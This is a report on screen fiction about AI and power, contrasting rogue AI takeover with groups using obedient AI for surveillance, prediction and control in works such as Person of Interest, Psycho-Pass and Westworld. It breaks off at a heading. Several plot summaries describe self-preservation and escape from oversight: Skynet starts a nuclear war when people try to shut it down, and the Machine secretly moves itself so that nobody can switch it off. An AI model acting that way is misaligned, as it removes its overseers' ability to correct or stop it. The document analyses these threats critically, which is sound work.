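# Film and television stories in which cabals, companies and states use AI for control

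## Two kinds of story about AI and power

Artificial intelligence (AI), meaning computer systems that do work that otherwise requires human thought, has appeared on screen for almost a century. Fritz Lang's *Metropolis* (1927) put a humanlike machine in a city divided between masters and workers, and VoegelinView's *Predicting Our Own Demise* lists class oppression and the use of technology to deceive among the film's themes. Many films and series since then have been about who would hold power in a world with thinking machines.

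Many stories about AI and power depict a rogue AI takeover, in which an AI seizes power for its own ends, against the people who built or ran it. Others depict an AI-enabled power grab, in which a person or small group uses an AI that obeys them to take or entrench power over everyone else. The person or group whose orders an AI carries out is its holder. Holders on screen include secret agencies, companies, ruling parties and cabals, which are small groups that act in secret to gain or keep power they have no accepted right to. This report covers screen fiction in which an AI strengthens its holder, including small cases where the holder wants only money or fame.

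### Telling them apart

The two plots have a lot in common, typically including a huge computer and a public that doesn't know what the computer is doing. It helps to ask of any such story who sets the AI's goals, who can switch it off, and who gains from what it does.

James Cameron's *The Terminator* (1984) is the standard rogue story. Skynet, a military computer system, becomes sentient and starts a nuclear war when humans try to shut it down (Coyle and Bahr, 2026, *AI might be watching you*, the Associated Press's list of AI films). An account of film computers by KQED, the San Francisco public broadcaster, adds that Skynet's builders designed it to run without human input and that the war kills three billion people.

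The test only works if applied to the AI's goals at the moment of harm, because nearly every fictional AI starts out under somebody's orders. The armed forces gave Skynet its original job, but by the time the missiles fly, it is acting to save itself. People do try to switch it off, and their attempt sets off the war. Nobody on the human side gains anything, and even the generals who commissioned the system lose their country.

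*S1m0ne*, Andrew Niccol's comedy, is on the same Associated Press list but is the opposite on all three points. A director played by Al Pacino loses his leading actress and replaces her with a computer-generated one, who never complains and becomes the biggest star in the world. He decides what she does on screen. The program has no goal of outlasting him and runs only when he runs it. He saves his film, while the audience adores someone who does not exist. No government falls in *S1m0ne*, but the same program, unchanged, would serve a power grab if a ruling party controlled it and used it to create a newsreader instead of a film star.

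The three answers can differ. Some films are harder to classify because a government builds a machine to rule through and then ends up taking orders from it.

### What a holder gets from an AI

An AI can do four things for a small group that would otherwise take a great many people.

- Watching: surveillance AI combines cameras, calls and records to find and follow people automatically, so a few people can keep track of their opponents without a large force of informers.
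- Predicting: a predictive system forecasts what people will do and lets others act on the forecast, which allows a group to stop a rival or a protest before it starts.
- Fabricating: a deepfake is video, sound or images generated by AI to show something that did not happen, and it supplies a scandal or a pretext on demand.
- Using force: armed machines can take the place of soldiers and police, who sometimes refuse to fire.

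Bill Hibbard, a researcher at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, explained the attraction of three of these in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2015). He wrote that robot armies would let a few people rule by force without the cooperation of citizen soldiers. He also argued that an AI serving one person works better the more it knows about everybody else, so it will spy on the public unless its owner values the public's privacy. To illustrate prediction, he invented a company, Omniscience, that gives everyone an electronic companion to talk to. The companions send what they learn to a central server, which works out who influences whom, forecasts which ideas will spread, and finds ways to promote policies that favour the company.

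### Hibbard's claim and what it does to the remedies

The same book contains an early statement of the difference between the two kinds of story. Hibbard wrote that Hollywood pits AI against humanity, but that the more likely danger is AI helping "a small group of humans to gain power" over everyone else. He also argued that a rogue superintelligence would not lose to human fighters, as the machines do in the *Terminator* series. It would outwit people, and they might never learn what had beaten them.

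Hibbard also put the holder into mathematics, which makes the first test exact. Suppose an AI chooses whatever scores highest on this sum:

u(outcome) = Σ c(d) · u_d(outcome)

Here u_d is the value that person d would place on the outcome, c(d) is the weight that the AI gives to that person, and the weights add up to one. If every human being has the same weight, the AI works for humanity at large. (Hibbard would also adjust the sum so that gains to the least satisfied people count for more.) A company could set the weights in proportion to the shares each person owns, which would give anyone without shares a weight of zero. In the extreme case, the sum covers a single person whose weight is one. The arithmetic is still sound in that case, and the AI has no technical fault. A rogue AI would be one whose score no longer depends on anybody's values.

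Hibbard gave reasons, but no probabilities, for considering the second threat likelier. He pointed to the temptation that such power would pose, to the record of small groups that have taken control of societies, and to experiments in which people with social power sought less information about others and stereotyped them more. These reasons make it plausible that people who control a powerful AI would abuse it, but they are little help in estimating how often an AI would escape control. On that point he relied on his stated belief that researchers will solve the technical problems of designing ethical AI. A reader who doubts this has no reason to rank the rogue machine second. His own example also blurs the line between the two threats. The head of Omniscience cannot follow what the server has learned about society, so he tells it to maximise profits and leaves it to do so, and by then it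 is no longer obvious which of them is in charge.

The ranking of the two threats matters less than their remedies, which differ. Stopping a rogue AI requires better control of the machine, through goals that match what people want, tests before release and a shutdown that works. A reliable off switch would have stopped Skynet. In a power grab, the off switch already works, but the wrong person controls it. The remedy is a court, legislature, outside inspector or electorate that can force its use, and a rule that stops the holder from quietly dismissing them. Research on how small groups might actually seize power with AI starts from the same worry.

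Progress on one problem can make the other worse, since a cabal would want an AI that reliably does as it is told. Hibbard saw a version of this risk in safety testing. He proposed testing each new design in a simulated world before letting it act in the real one, but noted that the testers would be intelligent enough to realise the system could serve their private purposes if they released it. His answer was to make the test results public. He also argued that an AI that had learned the values of all humanity would be unlikely to stage a coup for an elite. That would deal with both threats, though somebody would still have to decide whose values to include.

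Checking the power of those who control AI is also difficult, and Hibbard called the problem a real dilemma. A single powerful system gives whoever runs it absolute power. Many private systems would compete on behalf of their owners, and that competition could harm people who own none.

Scholars have also criticised the confusion between the two threats. *Method, Mind, and Morality* (2026), a study of how people make sense of AI, cites Johnson and Verdicchio's warning that debates about AI risk can confuse the autonomy of machines with the autonomy of the humans who drive the harm. They propose treating the people around a program as part of the AI system. An audience that watched *The Terminator* this way would think more about whoever decided to build a defence network with no human in it.

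### How common each kind of story is

Popular writing mostly uses "AI films" to mean films about rogue AI. Coyle and Bahr introduce their July 2026 list as a look at screen stories of AI "actually taking over the world, and more". In six of its ten films a machine acts against the people around it: *The Terminator*, *2001: A Space Odyssey*, *WALL-E*, *Blade Runner*, *Ex Machina* and *The Mitchells vs. the Machines*. The computer in *WarGames* nearly starts a nuclear war because it cannot tell a game from reality. *Her* and *Interstellar* have AI companions and helpers. That leaves *S1m0ne* as the only film on the list about an AI that simply does what the person controlling it wants. *The Mitchells vs. the Machines* could have been another, since a technology monopoly has fed its customers' data to a phone assistant, but the assistant then begins its own takeover.

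*Why do so many films show AI going rogue*, a 2024 essay for the Irish broadcaster RTÉ by Paula Murphy, who wrote the book *AI in the Movies*, uses Netflix's *Atlas* as its example. The film's villain overwrites his programming, frees other AIs and leads an uprising that kills three million people. Murphy calls this plot the "most familiar trope in AI film" and traces it back to *The Invisible Boy* (1957), whose inventor announces the revolt of the machine. KQED similarly describes the history as technology running wild from *2001* onwards. *15 AI Movies to Add to Your Summer Watchlist*, from Partnership on AI, a non-profit that works on responsible AI, says that people asked to think of AI often picture a killer robot, a rogue computer or a humanoid child.

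These lists and essays are good evidence of what journalists and critics consider an AI film, but they cannot show what share of AI films have a person or group controlling the AI, because the films were not chosen at random. An editor who picks ten famous titles is selecting for fame, and an essay that begins with *Atlas* will naturally be about rebel robots.

Researchers have made similar claims with somewhat more evidence. According to *Classification Schemas for Artificial Intelligence Failures* (2019), most shows about AI failure follow the *Terminator* pattern, in which a massive AI becomes self-aware and tries to destroy humanity. The paper's focus on failure skews this judgement, because "failure" fits a machine that turns on its makers much better than one that works as its owners intended. *Position* (2024), a paper against unscientific claims about machine intelligence, draws on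 a study of 134 highly rated science-fiction films and describes a common plot in which people look down on a self-aware AI that wants to survive, and the conflict grows until the AI threatens humanity. That study looked at robots, so a company's database or a ministry's cameras would not have counted. Hudson, Finn and Wylie also treat the killer robot as the familiar story in *What can science fiction tell us about the future of artificial intelligence* (2023), and reviewed almost 100 recent works for themes closer to near-term policy.

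None of these sorts films by whom the AI serves. The most systematic study of a large set comes close but doesn't do so either. *The Fictional Archetypes of AI* (Peiro, Loup and Aroles, 2025) analyses 565 pages of synopses of 113 films from the Internet Movie Database (IMDb), using software that groups passages by the words they share. The largest of the six groups, named "antagonist", holds 27 per cent of the classified text, which does not mean that 27 per cent of the films have an AI villain. The group's typical words are "gun", "shoot", "door" and "truck", and it puts the *Terminator* films together with *RoboCop*, whose hero is a robot policeman. Shared words don't show whom the AI serves, because a synopsis describes a car chase in much the same way whoever ordered it.

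Their map of the results has the same gap. One axis runs from individual machines to whole systems, and the other from AI for humanity to AI against it. "Support", the second-largest group at 22 per cent, sits on the "for humanity" side and consists mainly of *Star Wars*, yet its characteristic words include "rebel", "imperial" and "troop". In those films some humans use machines to fight other humans, which the second axis cannot show.

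The closest thing to a count by type of threat is an older, less formal project, *Untold AI* (2018), a series of posts on a blog about science-fiction interfaces. The designer Christopher Noessel collected about 120 films and series for it, starting with sticky notes at a retreat in Norway and adding titles from Wikipedia and IMDb. He then labelled each one with as many lessons about what we should do about AI as seemed to fit.

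"AI will be useful servants" ranked first, "Evil will use AI for Evil" second and "AI will seek to subjugate us" third. "AI will deceive us", which covers both fake media and machines that pass for human, was fourth. "AI will seek to eliminate humans", the plot of *The Terminator*, was only fourteenth, just behind "Who controls the drones has the power". "AI will make privacy impossible" was twenty-second.

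That ranking deserves little weight. *Untold AI* describes the tagging as more craft than science and says it is probably biased towards work in English, and its list stops in 2018. One story can carry several lessons, and Noessel divides rogue machines among at least four, including "AI will be evil" and "AI will seek liberation", so rogue stories could still outnumber the rest if combined. The term "evil" is also broad enough to cover any villain with a robot. Even so, obedient machines in bad hands appear far more often in Noessel's list than in the Associated Press's ten, and Hibbard's complaint fits the way people summarise AI films better than it fits this larger set.

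## AI that watches everyone for an agency or a company

Watching is the first of the four things an AI can do for a small group, because the group has to know who its opponents are before it can act against them. Offices of all kinds have long kept files on people. Surveillance AI turns those files into power for whoever controls it, in four steps.

1. It joins separate records. A phone company knows whom a woman calls, her bank knows where she spends money, and a camera at the station catches her face. Each record tells little, and different staff look after each one. Once a system attaches them all to one name, whoever runs it can see her friends, her movements and her habits.
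2. It removes the need for human watchers. Following one person day and night takes at least two agents on each of three shifts, so a group that wanted to follow a thousand opponents would need six thousand agents it could trust. A computer system needs more storage and electricity instead, and no part of it will ring a journalist.
3. It finds opponents early. Agents must choose a target before they start. A system that records everybody lets its holder search backwards to see whom a troublesome person met last month. It can also list everyone who has written to a particular reporter, before any of them has done anything in public.
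4. It hides who is looking. A detective who asks a bank for records leaves a trail at the bank. A search inside the joined system involves no outsider, and the agents who act on the result need not know where it came from.

### When people do the watching

Tony Scott's *Enemy of the State* (1998) has nearly all of this, but no software that can watch by itself. Thomas Reynolds, an official at the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts communications for the US government, has a congressman murdered for opposing a surveillance bill. A wildlife researcher's camera accidentally films the killing. Chased by Reynolds's men, the researcher slips the recording to a lawyer, Robert Clayton Dean, without Dean noticing. Reynolds's team hides trackers in Dean's clothes, follows him by satellite and listens to his calls. It also wrecks his reputation, and he loses his job and his money and is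 separated from his wife for a while.

People do all the surveillance work. Technicians search the databases and watch the satellite pictures while agents chase Dean through the streets. Following one man keeps all of them busy, so Reynolds could not do the same to a thousand people. Employees who leave the agency also take their skills with them. Dean survives because Brill, a former NSA man, knows how the tracking works and turns it on Reynolds.

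Gene Hackman, who plays Brill, had already played a surveillance expert in *The Conversation*. In *Art imitating life*, an article for an association of privacy professionals, Chiavetta groups that film with smaller stories in which surveillance wears away one person's sanity, and separates them from stories about regimes that control a population, like the one in Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. *Enemy of the State* combines both kinds of story. The team hunts one man, but Reynolds ordered the murder to win a law that would put everyone under his surveillance. He still needs Congress to pass it and his staff to keep quiet.

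### The Machine and its limits

*Person of Interest*, which Jonathan Nolan created for the American network CBS, follows all four steps over 103 episodes from 2011 to 2016. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the US government wants a system that can find terrorists before they strike. Harold Finch, a reclusive billionaire programmer, builds one called the Machine, while his business partner, Nathan Ingram, deals with the officials. The Machine uses camera footage and electronic communications to identify people who are planning to kill.

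Finch distrusts his customers, so he builds a system that officials cannot search or point at a person. They can't use it to find out what a senator said on the phone last night, for example. It gives them only the Social Security number of someone involved in a coming attack. They learn nothing else about the crime, including whether the person is the killer or the victim, so agents must investigate every number themselves.

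The Machine also detects ordinary murders. The government considers these irrelevant to national security, so the Machine deletes its records of them each night. Finch secretly arranges to receive the numbers from these cases and hires John Reese, a former CIA operative, to help the people involved. Most of the weekly plots follow their cases.

Flashbacks show Finch applying the same caution to himself. He tests the young Machine at blackjack, wins a lot of money, then loses it on purpose because he thinks the winnings are wrong. When it warns him to get out of the way of a car, he tells it that its purpose is to protect people in general. In Hibbard's sum, an AI gives each person a weight. In those terms, Finch insists that his own weight should be no larger than anyone else's.

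However, his limits cover only what leaves the Machine, not what officials do to keep it secret. Alicia Corwin, the government's liaison, warns Ingram that the system will flag anyone who discovers that it exists. Ingram concludes that the government will turn it on its own citizens and asks Finch for a safeguard. Finch refuses, so Ingram builds one himself and starts trying to save people whose numbers the government discards. When he decides to go to the press, the head of the programme, a woman known only as Control, approves a suicide bombing that kills him at the ferry where he is meeting Finch. An NSA analyst who later comes across the Machine in a security report also becomes a target.

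The people who do the killing know little about how their targets are chosen. Sameen Shaw, an assassin for a military intelligence unit, acts on the Machine's numbers for years without knowing that they come from a computer, so she could not have told a court who chose her victims. Her employers also betray her.

Officials keep trying to gain access to the Machine. Denton Weeks, the NSA deputy director who commissioned it, tries to seize control of it during development. A hacker assigned to find a way in fails, but learns enough that Control wants him dead. A government lawyer offers Finch complete independence if he will find the Machine or build another. Control threatens to kill Finch or an old friend unless one of them hands over an AI. She also tortures Root, a hacker with whom the Machine communicates.

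Finch's last safeguard is a hidden piece of code that frees the Machine to protect itself if someone tampers with it. When a private firm, Decima Technologies, tries to break in, the Machine secretly has itself moved out of the nuclear site in Washington State where the government kept it. This defeats both the firm and the officials, but the series takes seriously the fact that nobody, including Finch, can now shut the Machine down. By making the AI harder for anyone to control, he has protected the public from people who would misuse it, but the public now depends on the values he gave it.

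The weekly format also makes surveillance look kind, since nearly every episode ends with computer surveillance saving someone's life. Nolan said people had occasionally accused the show of making excuses for the surveillance state. He rejected the charge, saying the show was cynical in its premise that total surveillance had already arrived.

### How Decima obtains the feeds

John Greer, a former MI6 officer, runs Decima. After failing to capture the Machine, he turns to Samaritan, a rival AI that Finch's university friend Arthur Claypool had been building at the NSA. Congress ended that project when Finch finished the Machine first. Samaritan lacks the restrictions Finch placed on the Machine, so an operator can name a person and tell it to find him.

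Claypool has kept a copy in a bank deposit box, and Finch talks him into destroying it. But the bank manager is an impostor working for Decima and has already swapped the drives for replicas, so Greer now has the software. His people also take an advanced chip that the NSA has been testing, and a corrupt energy executive ships generators to the United States to power the system.

Greer still needs the data, and stealing a drive once would not be enough because a surveillance system needs new footage and calls every second. In the series, these flow through the government, so Greer uses several methods at once to influence the officials who control them.

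- He buys a legislator. Congressman Roger McCourt, an opponent of mass surveillance, agrees to support a law giving Decima access to the government's feeds, in return for tips on shares.
- He removes the competition. Vigilance, a violent group that campaigns for privacy, publishes secret documents about the Machine. Senator Ross Garrison, who oversees the programme, denies that the Machine exists and orders Control to shut it down. The government loses its warnings of terrorism.
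- He offers a free trial. Garrison lets Decima run Samaritan on live data for 24 hours. Greer's first order is to find Finch. When the system cannot, Decima uses it to find Finch's fiancée, kidnaps her and exchanges her for him.
- He supplies an emergency. Vigilance kidnaps Garrison, Control and others and puts them on trial for spying on the public. A bomb destroys the building. Garrison, who has escaped, sees the explosion and authorises Greer to switch Samaritan on with full access.

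Greer had created Vigilance himself. Years earlier he had anonymously recruited its leader, Peter Collier, whose brother had killed himself after the authorities falsely accused him of terrorism and held him without trial. Collier believes he is fighting surveillance until Greer tells him the truth, shortly before one of Greer's men shoots him. Collier's leak destroys the government's trust in the AI that had limits, and his apparent atrocity strengthens the case for replacing it with an unrestricted one.

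The Machine gave Finch's team McCourt's number, and Reese concluded that they were meant to kill him. Finch would not accept an assassination, even one directed by a system he had built to value life, and left the team. The plot treats his refusal as decent, but also as the loss of the team's one chance to stop Decima.

In *Person of Interest*, Decima's takeover of the NSA's surveillance feeds looks almost lawful from outside, because a senator, Garrison, gives the last permission. Oversight of the data fails because Finch had put his restrictions into one program, while the cameras and phone lines that fed it stayed open to whatever program came next. Secrecy let Garrison decide without a public hearing, where somebody might have asked who had set off the bomb. It is implausible that a single senator would have that much authority. The trial run of Samaritan is more believable, and it resembles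 Hibbard's worry that people testing a powerful AI would notice how well it could serve them privately. Greer gets his feeds and soon asks Samaritan what its commands are.

### A company whose users do the watching

In *The Circle* (2017), James Ponsoldt's film of Dave Eggers's novel, an enormous internet company needs no permission from the state because its customers supply the data. Mae Holland takes a job at the company, the Circle, where one of the founders, Eamon Bailey, presents small, cheap cameras that anyone can leave anywhere to send pictures to the web. After the cameras help rescuers save Mae from drowning, she agrees to wear one all day and becomes famous. A politician promises to do the same, and Mae proposes that people vote through their Circle accounts.

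The company then demonstrates a service for finding people, and users around the world locate a fugitive within minutes. The audience asks to find someone who is not a criminal, and chooses Mae's friend Mercer, who has withdrawn from the internet. Strangers with phones and a drone chase his truck until he drives off a bridge and dies.

Software helps with the search, but millions of unpaid people do the work that technicians did for Reynolds. They are also much harder to expose as a conspiracy, since each has only joined in a game. A person who puts up a camera consents to surveillance on behalf of everyone who walks past, though some people, like Mercer, have plainly refused it. *Person of Interest* makes a similar point in an episode about Lifetrace, a company that sells the details of people's lives. Its owner calls the service harmless, but a man uses it to follow his former girlfriend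 and kills her.

At the end of *The Circle*, Mae invites Bailey and his partner to live under the cameras too, and releases their private messages to the audience. This undermines the fourth step, secrecy about who is watching, and the founders lose their advantage, but the cameras stay. The film leaves unclear whether this is a victory and who will run the company afterwards. Who runs it matters a good deal if the company also counts the votes.

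### A hard case in Gotham

Nolan also wrote *The Dark Knight* (2008) with his brother Christopher, who directed it. To find the Joker, a murderer who is terrorising Gotham, Batman secretly turns every mobile phone in the city into a microphone and a kind of sonar to produce a moving picture of the city and everyone in it. He asks Lucius Fox, who runs his company, to operate the system. Fox says this is too much power for one person, but he agrees to help once and says he will resign if the system stays. When they have caught the Joker, Fox types in his own name, as Batman told him to, and the equipment destroys itself.

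In *The Dark Knight*, Batman sets the AI's goals, and the AI obeys and can be switched off. He built the system in secret and chose its target without any public authority. The people of Gotham gain from the Joker's capture, but they never learn that their phones were used. The story isn't about a power grab, because Batman is after one man and gives up the system afterwards. He also gives sole access to Fox, his own company's chief executive, who could refuse him.

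The film presents this as an answer to the problem, but it is a weak one. Fox could object only after the system existed. If Batman had been less scrupulous, no outside check would have stopped him from keeping it for the next criminal. Garrison also thinks he is acting in an emergency. Destroying a system is a better safeguard than promising not to use it, provided that there is only one copy. Claypool destroyed what he thought were Samaritan's drives, but Greer already had the real ones. In Gotham, Fox and Batman would still know how to rebuild the system, and people would still carry the same phones.

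### The system that is never wrong

All these systems find the right person. *What Science Fiction Media Gets Wrong About Facial Recognition*, an essay Mehitabel Glenhaber wrote for a doctoral seminar in 2020, lists this as one of four ways in which films mislead. It describes facial recognition on screen as "inescapably accurate". The Terminator picks out its target from far away, and the hero of *Minority Report* can escape the scanners only by having his eyes removed. Real systems make mistakes all the time, and more often with some people than with others. Glenhaber cites Joy Buolamwini's work on software that is bad at telling Black people apart, and Os Keyes on systems that misgender transgender people. Exam software has treated the involuntary movements of autistic students as signs of cheating. Glenhaber argues that the future to fear is one where the systems are often wrong and people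 trust them anyway.

The essay argues from examples and does not count films, and some of its generalisations are too broad. It says facial recognition on film nearly always belongs to an oppressive government, which overlooks companies like the Circle. It also describes the fugitive hero as almost always a straight white man, but Will Smith played Dean in 1998. There is also a famous film about error, Terry Gilliam's *Brazil*, which Chiavetta calls a satirical take on Orwell. A dead fly in a printer changes one letter of a surname, and the police take away the wrong man, who dies. A clumsy bureaucracy is to blame, though, and the joke would not work with an intelligent machine.

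The essay is right about accuracy in this section's stories. Nolan admitted as much: "The science-fiction part of the show is that the Machine is accurate." Finch's team often misreads the numbers. It mistakes a building superintendent who is protecting a tenant for a stalker, and it rescues a therapist who is really Root and then kidnaps Finch. In each case the Machine has identified a relevant person, and the team has misjudged that person's role. The series comes closest to a false match with Collier's brother, and the script blames the authorities for his suffering.

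Arithmetic explains why a real system cannot behave like this. If police compare one photograph with N stored faces, and the software wrongly matches two different people in a fraction f of comparisons, the expected number of false matches is

N × f

If face recognition software makes one false match in every million comparisons, a search of ten million faces will return about ten strangers. A search of 300 million, roughly the adult population of a large country, will return about 300. If the culprit's photograph is not in the collection, everyone it returns will be innocent. Agencies and companies in these stories gain their reach by joining records, which also increases the number of false matches.

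In January 2025 the *Washington Post* reported that US police had wrongly arrested at least eight people after facial recognition matches, often without basic checks such as testing an alibi. That April, New York police arrested Trevis Williams for indecent exposure. Software had returned his photograph as a possible match for poor camera footage, and the victim had then picked him from a set of pictures. He was about eight inches taller than the man she had first described. In March 2026 news organisations reported that Angela Lipps, a Tennessee grandmother, had spent more than five months in jail because police in Fargo, North Dakota, had used facial recognition to link her to a bank fraud. Bank records showed that she had been in Tennessee at the time.

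Such cases come to light when a lawyer or reporter pursues them, so the known ones can't be used to estimate an error rate. They do show that the software rarely does the damage alone. Someone treats its list of lookalikes as an identification, and a witness who then sees the same face in a line-up may seem to confirm it.

People also choose how many errors to accept. Britain's Home Office acknowledged in December 2025 that the facial recognition used on the national police database was more likely to return false matches for Black and Asian people than for white people at some settings. The *Guardian* reported that police chiefs had raised the threshold for a match to reduce the bias, then lowered it again after forces complained that they were getting fewer leads. In the films the danger comes from the purpose of whoever controls the system, but these officers had an ordinary purpose and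 still preferred a setting that wrongly matched more people.

Stories in which the machine never makes mistakes do hide this. They lead viewers to ask whether they would be worth hunting, and most can reassure themselves that they would not. Glenhaber reports hearing this reasoning from friends who said the government's spying did not bother them personally. The evidence is anecdotal, but the reasoning fits the plots, in which innocent people have nothing to fear from the computer unless they have come across a secret, which Lipps had not.

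Making these systems more accurate would not prevent their abuse. A supplier can answer complaints about false matches with better software, but that software would also be more useful to Reynolds or Greer. Decima's plan never depends on an error, and a system that often confused one person with another would have made Finch's fiancée harder to find. Errors would hinder a cabal that needed to locate a few particular opponents, but they would matter much less to one that only wanted to frighten a population, because it could arrest roughly the right people. False matches and accurate surveillance also need different remedies. Bank records could clear Lipps because the accusation against her was false. Dean really did have the recording, so proving his identity would only have helped the people chasing him.

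## AI that predicts people's conduct and sorts them

The Machine in *Person of Interest* forecasts murders, but Finch's team has to investigate each forecast before acting on it. Under rule by prediction, whoever controls the system acts on forecasts without investigating them, even against people who have committed no offence. This would suit a cabal, because surveillance shows it who has already opposed it, while a good forecast also identifies people likely to oppose it later.

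Three activities go into rule by prediction, and the objections to them differ.

- Forecasting means estimating how a person will behave. On its own, it does nothing to that person.
- Assigning means using the forecast to decide who gets a job, a loan or an introduction to a partner. People who lose out may never learn why.
- Punishing in advance means locking up or killing someone for an act that has not happened.

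An episode of *Black Mirror* about personal ratings deals mostly with sorting people, and commentators often compare it with China's social credit system. In *Captain America: The Winter Soldier* (2014), gunships would kill people solely because of predictions about their conduct.

### Forecasts without a computer

Steven Spielberg's *Minority Report* (2002), based on a 1956 story by Philip K. Dick, is the best-known film about punishing people before they commit a crime. In a future Washington, three psychics called "precogs" have visions of murders that are about to happen. Police study the visions to work out the time and place, then arrest the future killer.

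The forecasts in *Minority Report* come from psychics called precogs rather than an AI, so the film is a boundary case. The police still decide what to do with the visions, and most of the plot would survive if a computer replaced the precogs. But a precog sees a particular man commit a particular murder, whereas a computer would compare him with people who have similar records and calculate how often they went on to kill. The police would then apply evidence about a group to one of its members.

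The film has become shorthand for any attempt to stop crime before it happens, according to a 2023 article in the ABA Journal, the magazine of the American Bar Association. The article also describes Geolitica, formerly PredPol, which fits that label only loosely because it forecasts where burglaries, thefts, assaults and car crimes will occur rather than who will commit them. Its chief executive, Brian MacDonald, said it uses the type, place and time of past crimes but no names, so that police can, for example, station an officer in a car park where thieves often strike. A wrong forecast would waste that officer's shift.

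Bail decisions are a closer match to *Minority Report*. American courts use algorithms to estimate whether a defendant will return for trial, and David Colarusso of Suffolk University Law School told the magazine that this resembles the film's premise because the defendant has not yet been convicted.

### A score for everyone

*Psycho-Pass*, an animated series from the Japanese studio Production I.G, first ran from October 2012 to March 2013, and two more series and several films followed. In the Japan of 2113, a computer network called the Sibyl System keeps the country peaceful while much of the outside world is at war. Siddiqui (2026), in *Law and Algorithmic Futures in Psycho-Pass*, stresses that this society adopted Sibyl because it wanted stability and efficiency, and that nobody imposed it from outside.

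Scanners and drones all over the city read people's state of mind. From each scan, Sibyl produces a Hue, a colour that shows stress, and a Crime Coefficient, a number that shows how inclined the person is to commit crime. Together they make up the person's Psycho-Pass, which changes constantly with new scans. Anyone whose Crime Coefficient rises above 100 becomes a "latent criminal" and faces therapy, detention or death. Lee (2026) points out in *Is Justice Just Data?* that this happens whether or not the person has broken a law.

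Police officers carry a weapon, the Dominator, that reads the coefficient of whoever it is pointed at. It stays locked if the coefficient is below a threshold, paralyses the target if it is above, and kills if it is high enough to suggest an immediate threat. Sibyl has to authorise the shot, and the only decision left to a human is whether to pull the trigger.

The first episode is about that decision. A man has kidnapped a woman, and the ordeal and the arrival of the police terrify her so much that her own score reaches the level at which the Dominator kills. Shinya Kogami, a member of the police team that finds her, is about to fire. Akane Tsunemori, an inspector on her first mission, paralyses Kogami instead, then speaks gently to the woman until her score falls.

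Sibyl also steers people into careers and towards partners, and those with bad scores have few options. One character has been a latent criminal since childhood. The police employ Kogami and other latent criminals as Enforcers to hunt the rest. In Clements's *Computer Says No*, the series' writer, Gen Urobuchi, explains that clever people do badly in this society because Sibyl does not count knowledge among the things that make people happy. According to the SF Encyclopedia's *Psycho-Pass* entry, Sibyl has edited the history available online, so citizens have little to compare their own society with.

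### The people inside Sibyl

The main villain, Shogo Makishima, is "criminally asymptomatic", which means that his reading stays low whatever he does. He murders Akane's friend in front of her while her Dominator will not fire. After the police capture him, Sibyl reveals that it is a network of human brains, all from criminally asymptomatic people, and invites him to add his own. It argues that such abnormal minds make up for the system's weaknesses. Makishima refuses, saying he would rather be a player than an umpire, and escapes.

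This makes Sibyl a hard case for the three questions about who sets an AI's goals, who can switch it off and who gains. The brains set the goals. Citizens cannot switch the system off and do not know what it is. The public gets safe streets, but the brains get power, the right to choose new members and freedom from the rule they apply to everyone else. Anime Feminist's *No Rest for the Wicked* points out the contradiction that Sibyl judges ordinary people by what they might do but these killers by what their brains could contribute.

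The Sibyl System in *Psycho-Pass* resembles a cabal, except that its members' brains are also the machinery. In an ordinary power grab, a court or parliament could in principle remove the person in power and keep the computer, or remove the computer and keep the person. Removing Sibyl's brains would leave Japan without the system that runs its police and job market. Akane learns the truth but goes on defending Sibyl, because the alternative on offer is Makishima, whose criticisms are sound but who commits murder. She believes that "The law doesn't protect people, people protect the law." The story is therefore closer to a power grab than to a rogue AI takeover, though no one could dismiss those who hold the power.

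In the second series of *Psycho-Pass*, from 2014, the villain is Kirito Kamui, who survived a plane crash because surgeons rebuilt his body with parts from many other people. The scanners cannot read him, and he asks whether Sibyl can judge itself. With Akane's help he aims a Dominator at Sibyl's brains, and several of them show readings above 300. A reviewer of the series for Anime News Network objected that such brains could not exist under the first series' rules, which admitted only criminally asymptomatic killers. The inconsistency matters politically because, if some of the brains score far above the threshold, they could have applied Sibyl's rule to themselves and have not. Siddiqui regards the episode as a gesture towards accountability but notes that the citizens still have no part in it.

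The third series, from 2019, introduces Bifrost, a secret organisation whose leading members bet on social and political events. They use Roundrobin, an old AI originally meant to find flaws in Sibyl. As Sibyl improves and Roundrobin finds fewer gaps, the gamblers start causing the events they have bet on. They split the work into small tasks for vulnerable people, often immigrants, who know too little about the purpose to feel guilty. Their Hue, which depends on what they feel, therefore never darkens and does not expose the conspiracy.

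### Rehoboam and its outliers

In the third season of *Westworld* (2020), a series created by Jonathan Nolan and Lisa Joy, a company called Incite runs Rehoboam, an AI that forecasts individual lives and steers them. Liam Dempsey Jr. is the firm's public face but knows little about the system. His late father built it with a partner, Engerraund Serac, who is secretly the richest man on Earth. Serac, who wanted to stop humanity from destroying itself, controls Rehoboam without holding any office.

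Most people under Rehoboam's influence do not know they have been sorted. Caleb, a former soldier, scrapes by on construction work and petty crime. Dolores, a humanlike robot who has escaped from the theme park of the earlier seasons, shows him his file. Rehoboam has forecast that he will kill himself within ten years and has restricted his opportunities for that reason. Sibyl's subjects can at least learn their own colour and number, but Caleb could not dispute his forecast because he didn't know about it.

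Rehoboam marks people who do not fit its forecasts as outliers, any one of whom could bring disaster. Serac's own brother is among them. Serac confines outliers in a secret facility in Mexico and tries to recondition them, but the treatment rarely works. Caleb discovers that he was one of the successes. The treatment turned him and his friend Francis into agents who caught other outliers, with a drug to dull their memories, and Rehoboam then manipulated him into killing Francis. As with the Enforcers in *Psycho-Pass*, those who control the system recruit labelled people to catch others with the same label. Confining outliers also makes Rehoboam look more accurate, because it removes the people whose conduct Rehoboam could not predict.

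Dolores's side eventually sends everyone their own file, and riots follow. Viewers could take the riots as proof that people will not accept rule by prediction once they know about it, or that Serac was right about them. Serac also cites a forecast that humanity will end within decades if his opponents' plan goes ahead. The forecast comes from Rehoboam, the system his opponents want to destroy, and nobody else can check it. Another character concludes that Rehoboam had only been delaying a collapse.

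In the last episode, Maeve, a robot Serac has been using as a fighter, hears whispering and realises that he has been repeating Rehoboam's words from a hidden earpiece. Serac built the system and his guards obey him, so whether he controlled it or only spoke for it depends on whether he could still have taken the earpiece out. Caleb gains control of Rehoboam and orders it to erase itself.

### A trial against the clock

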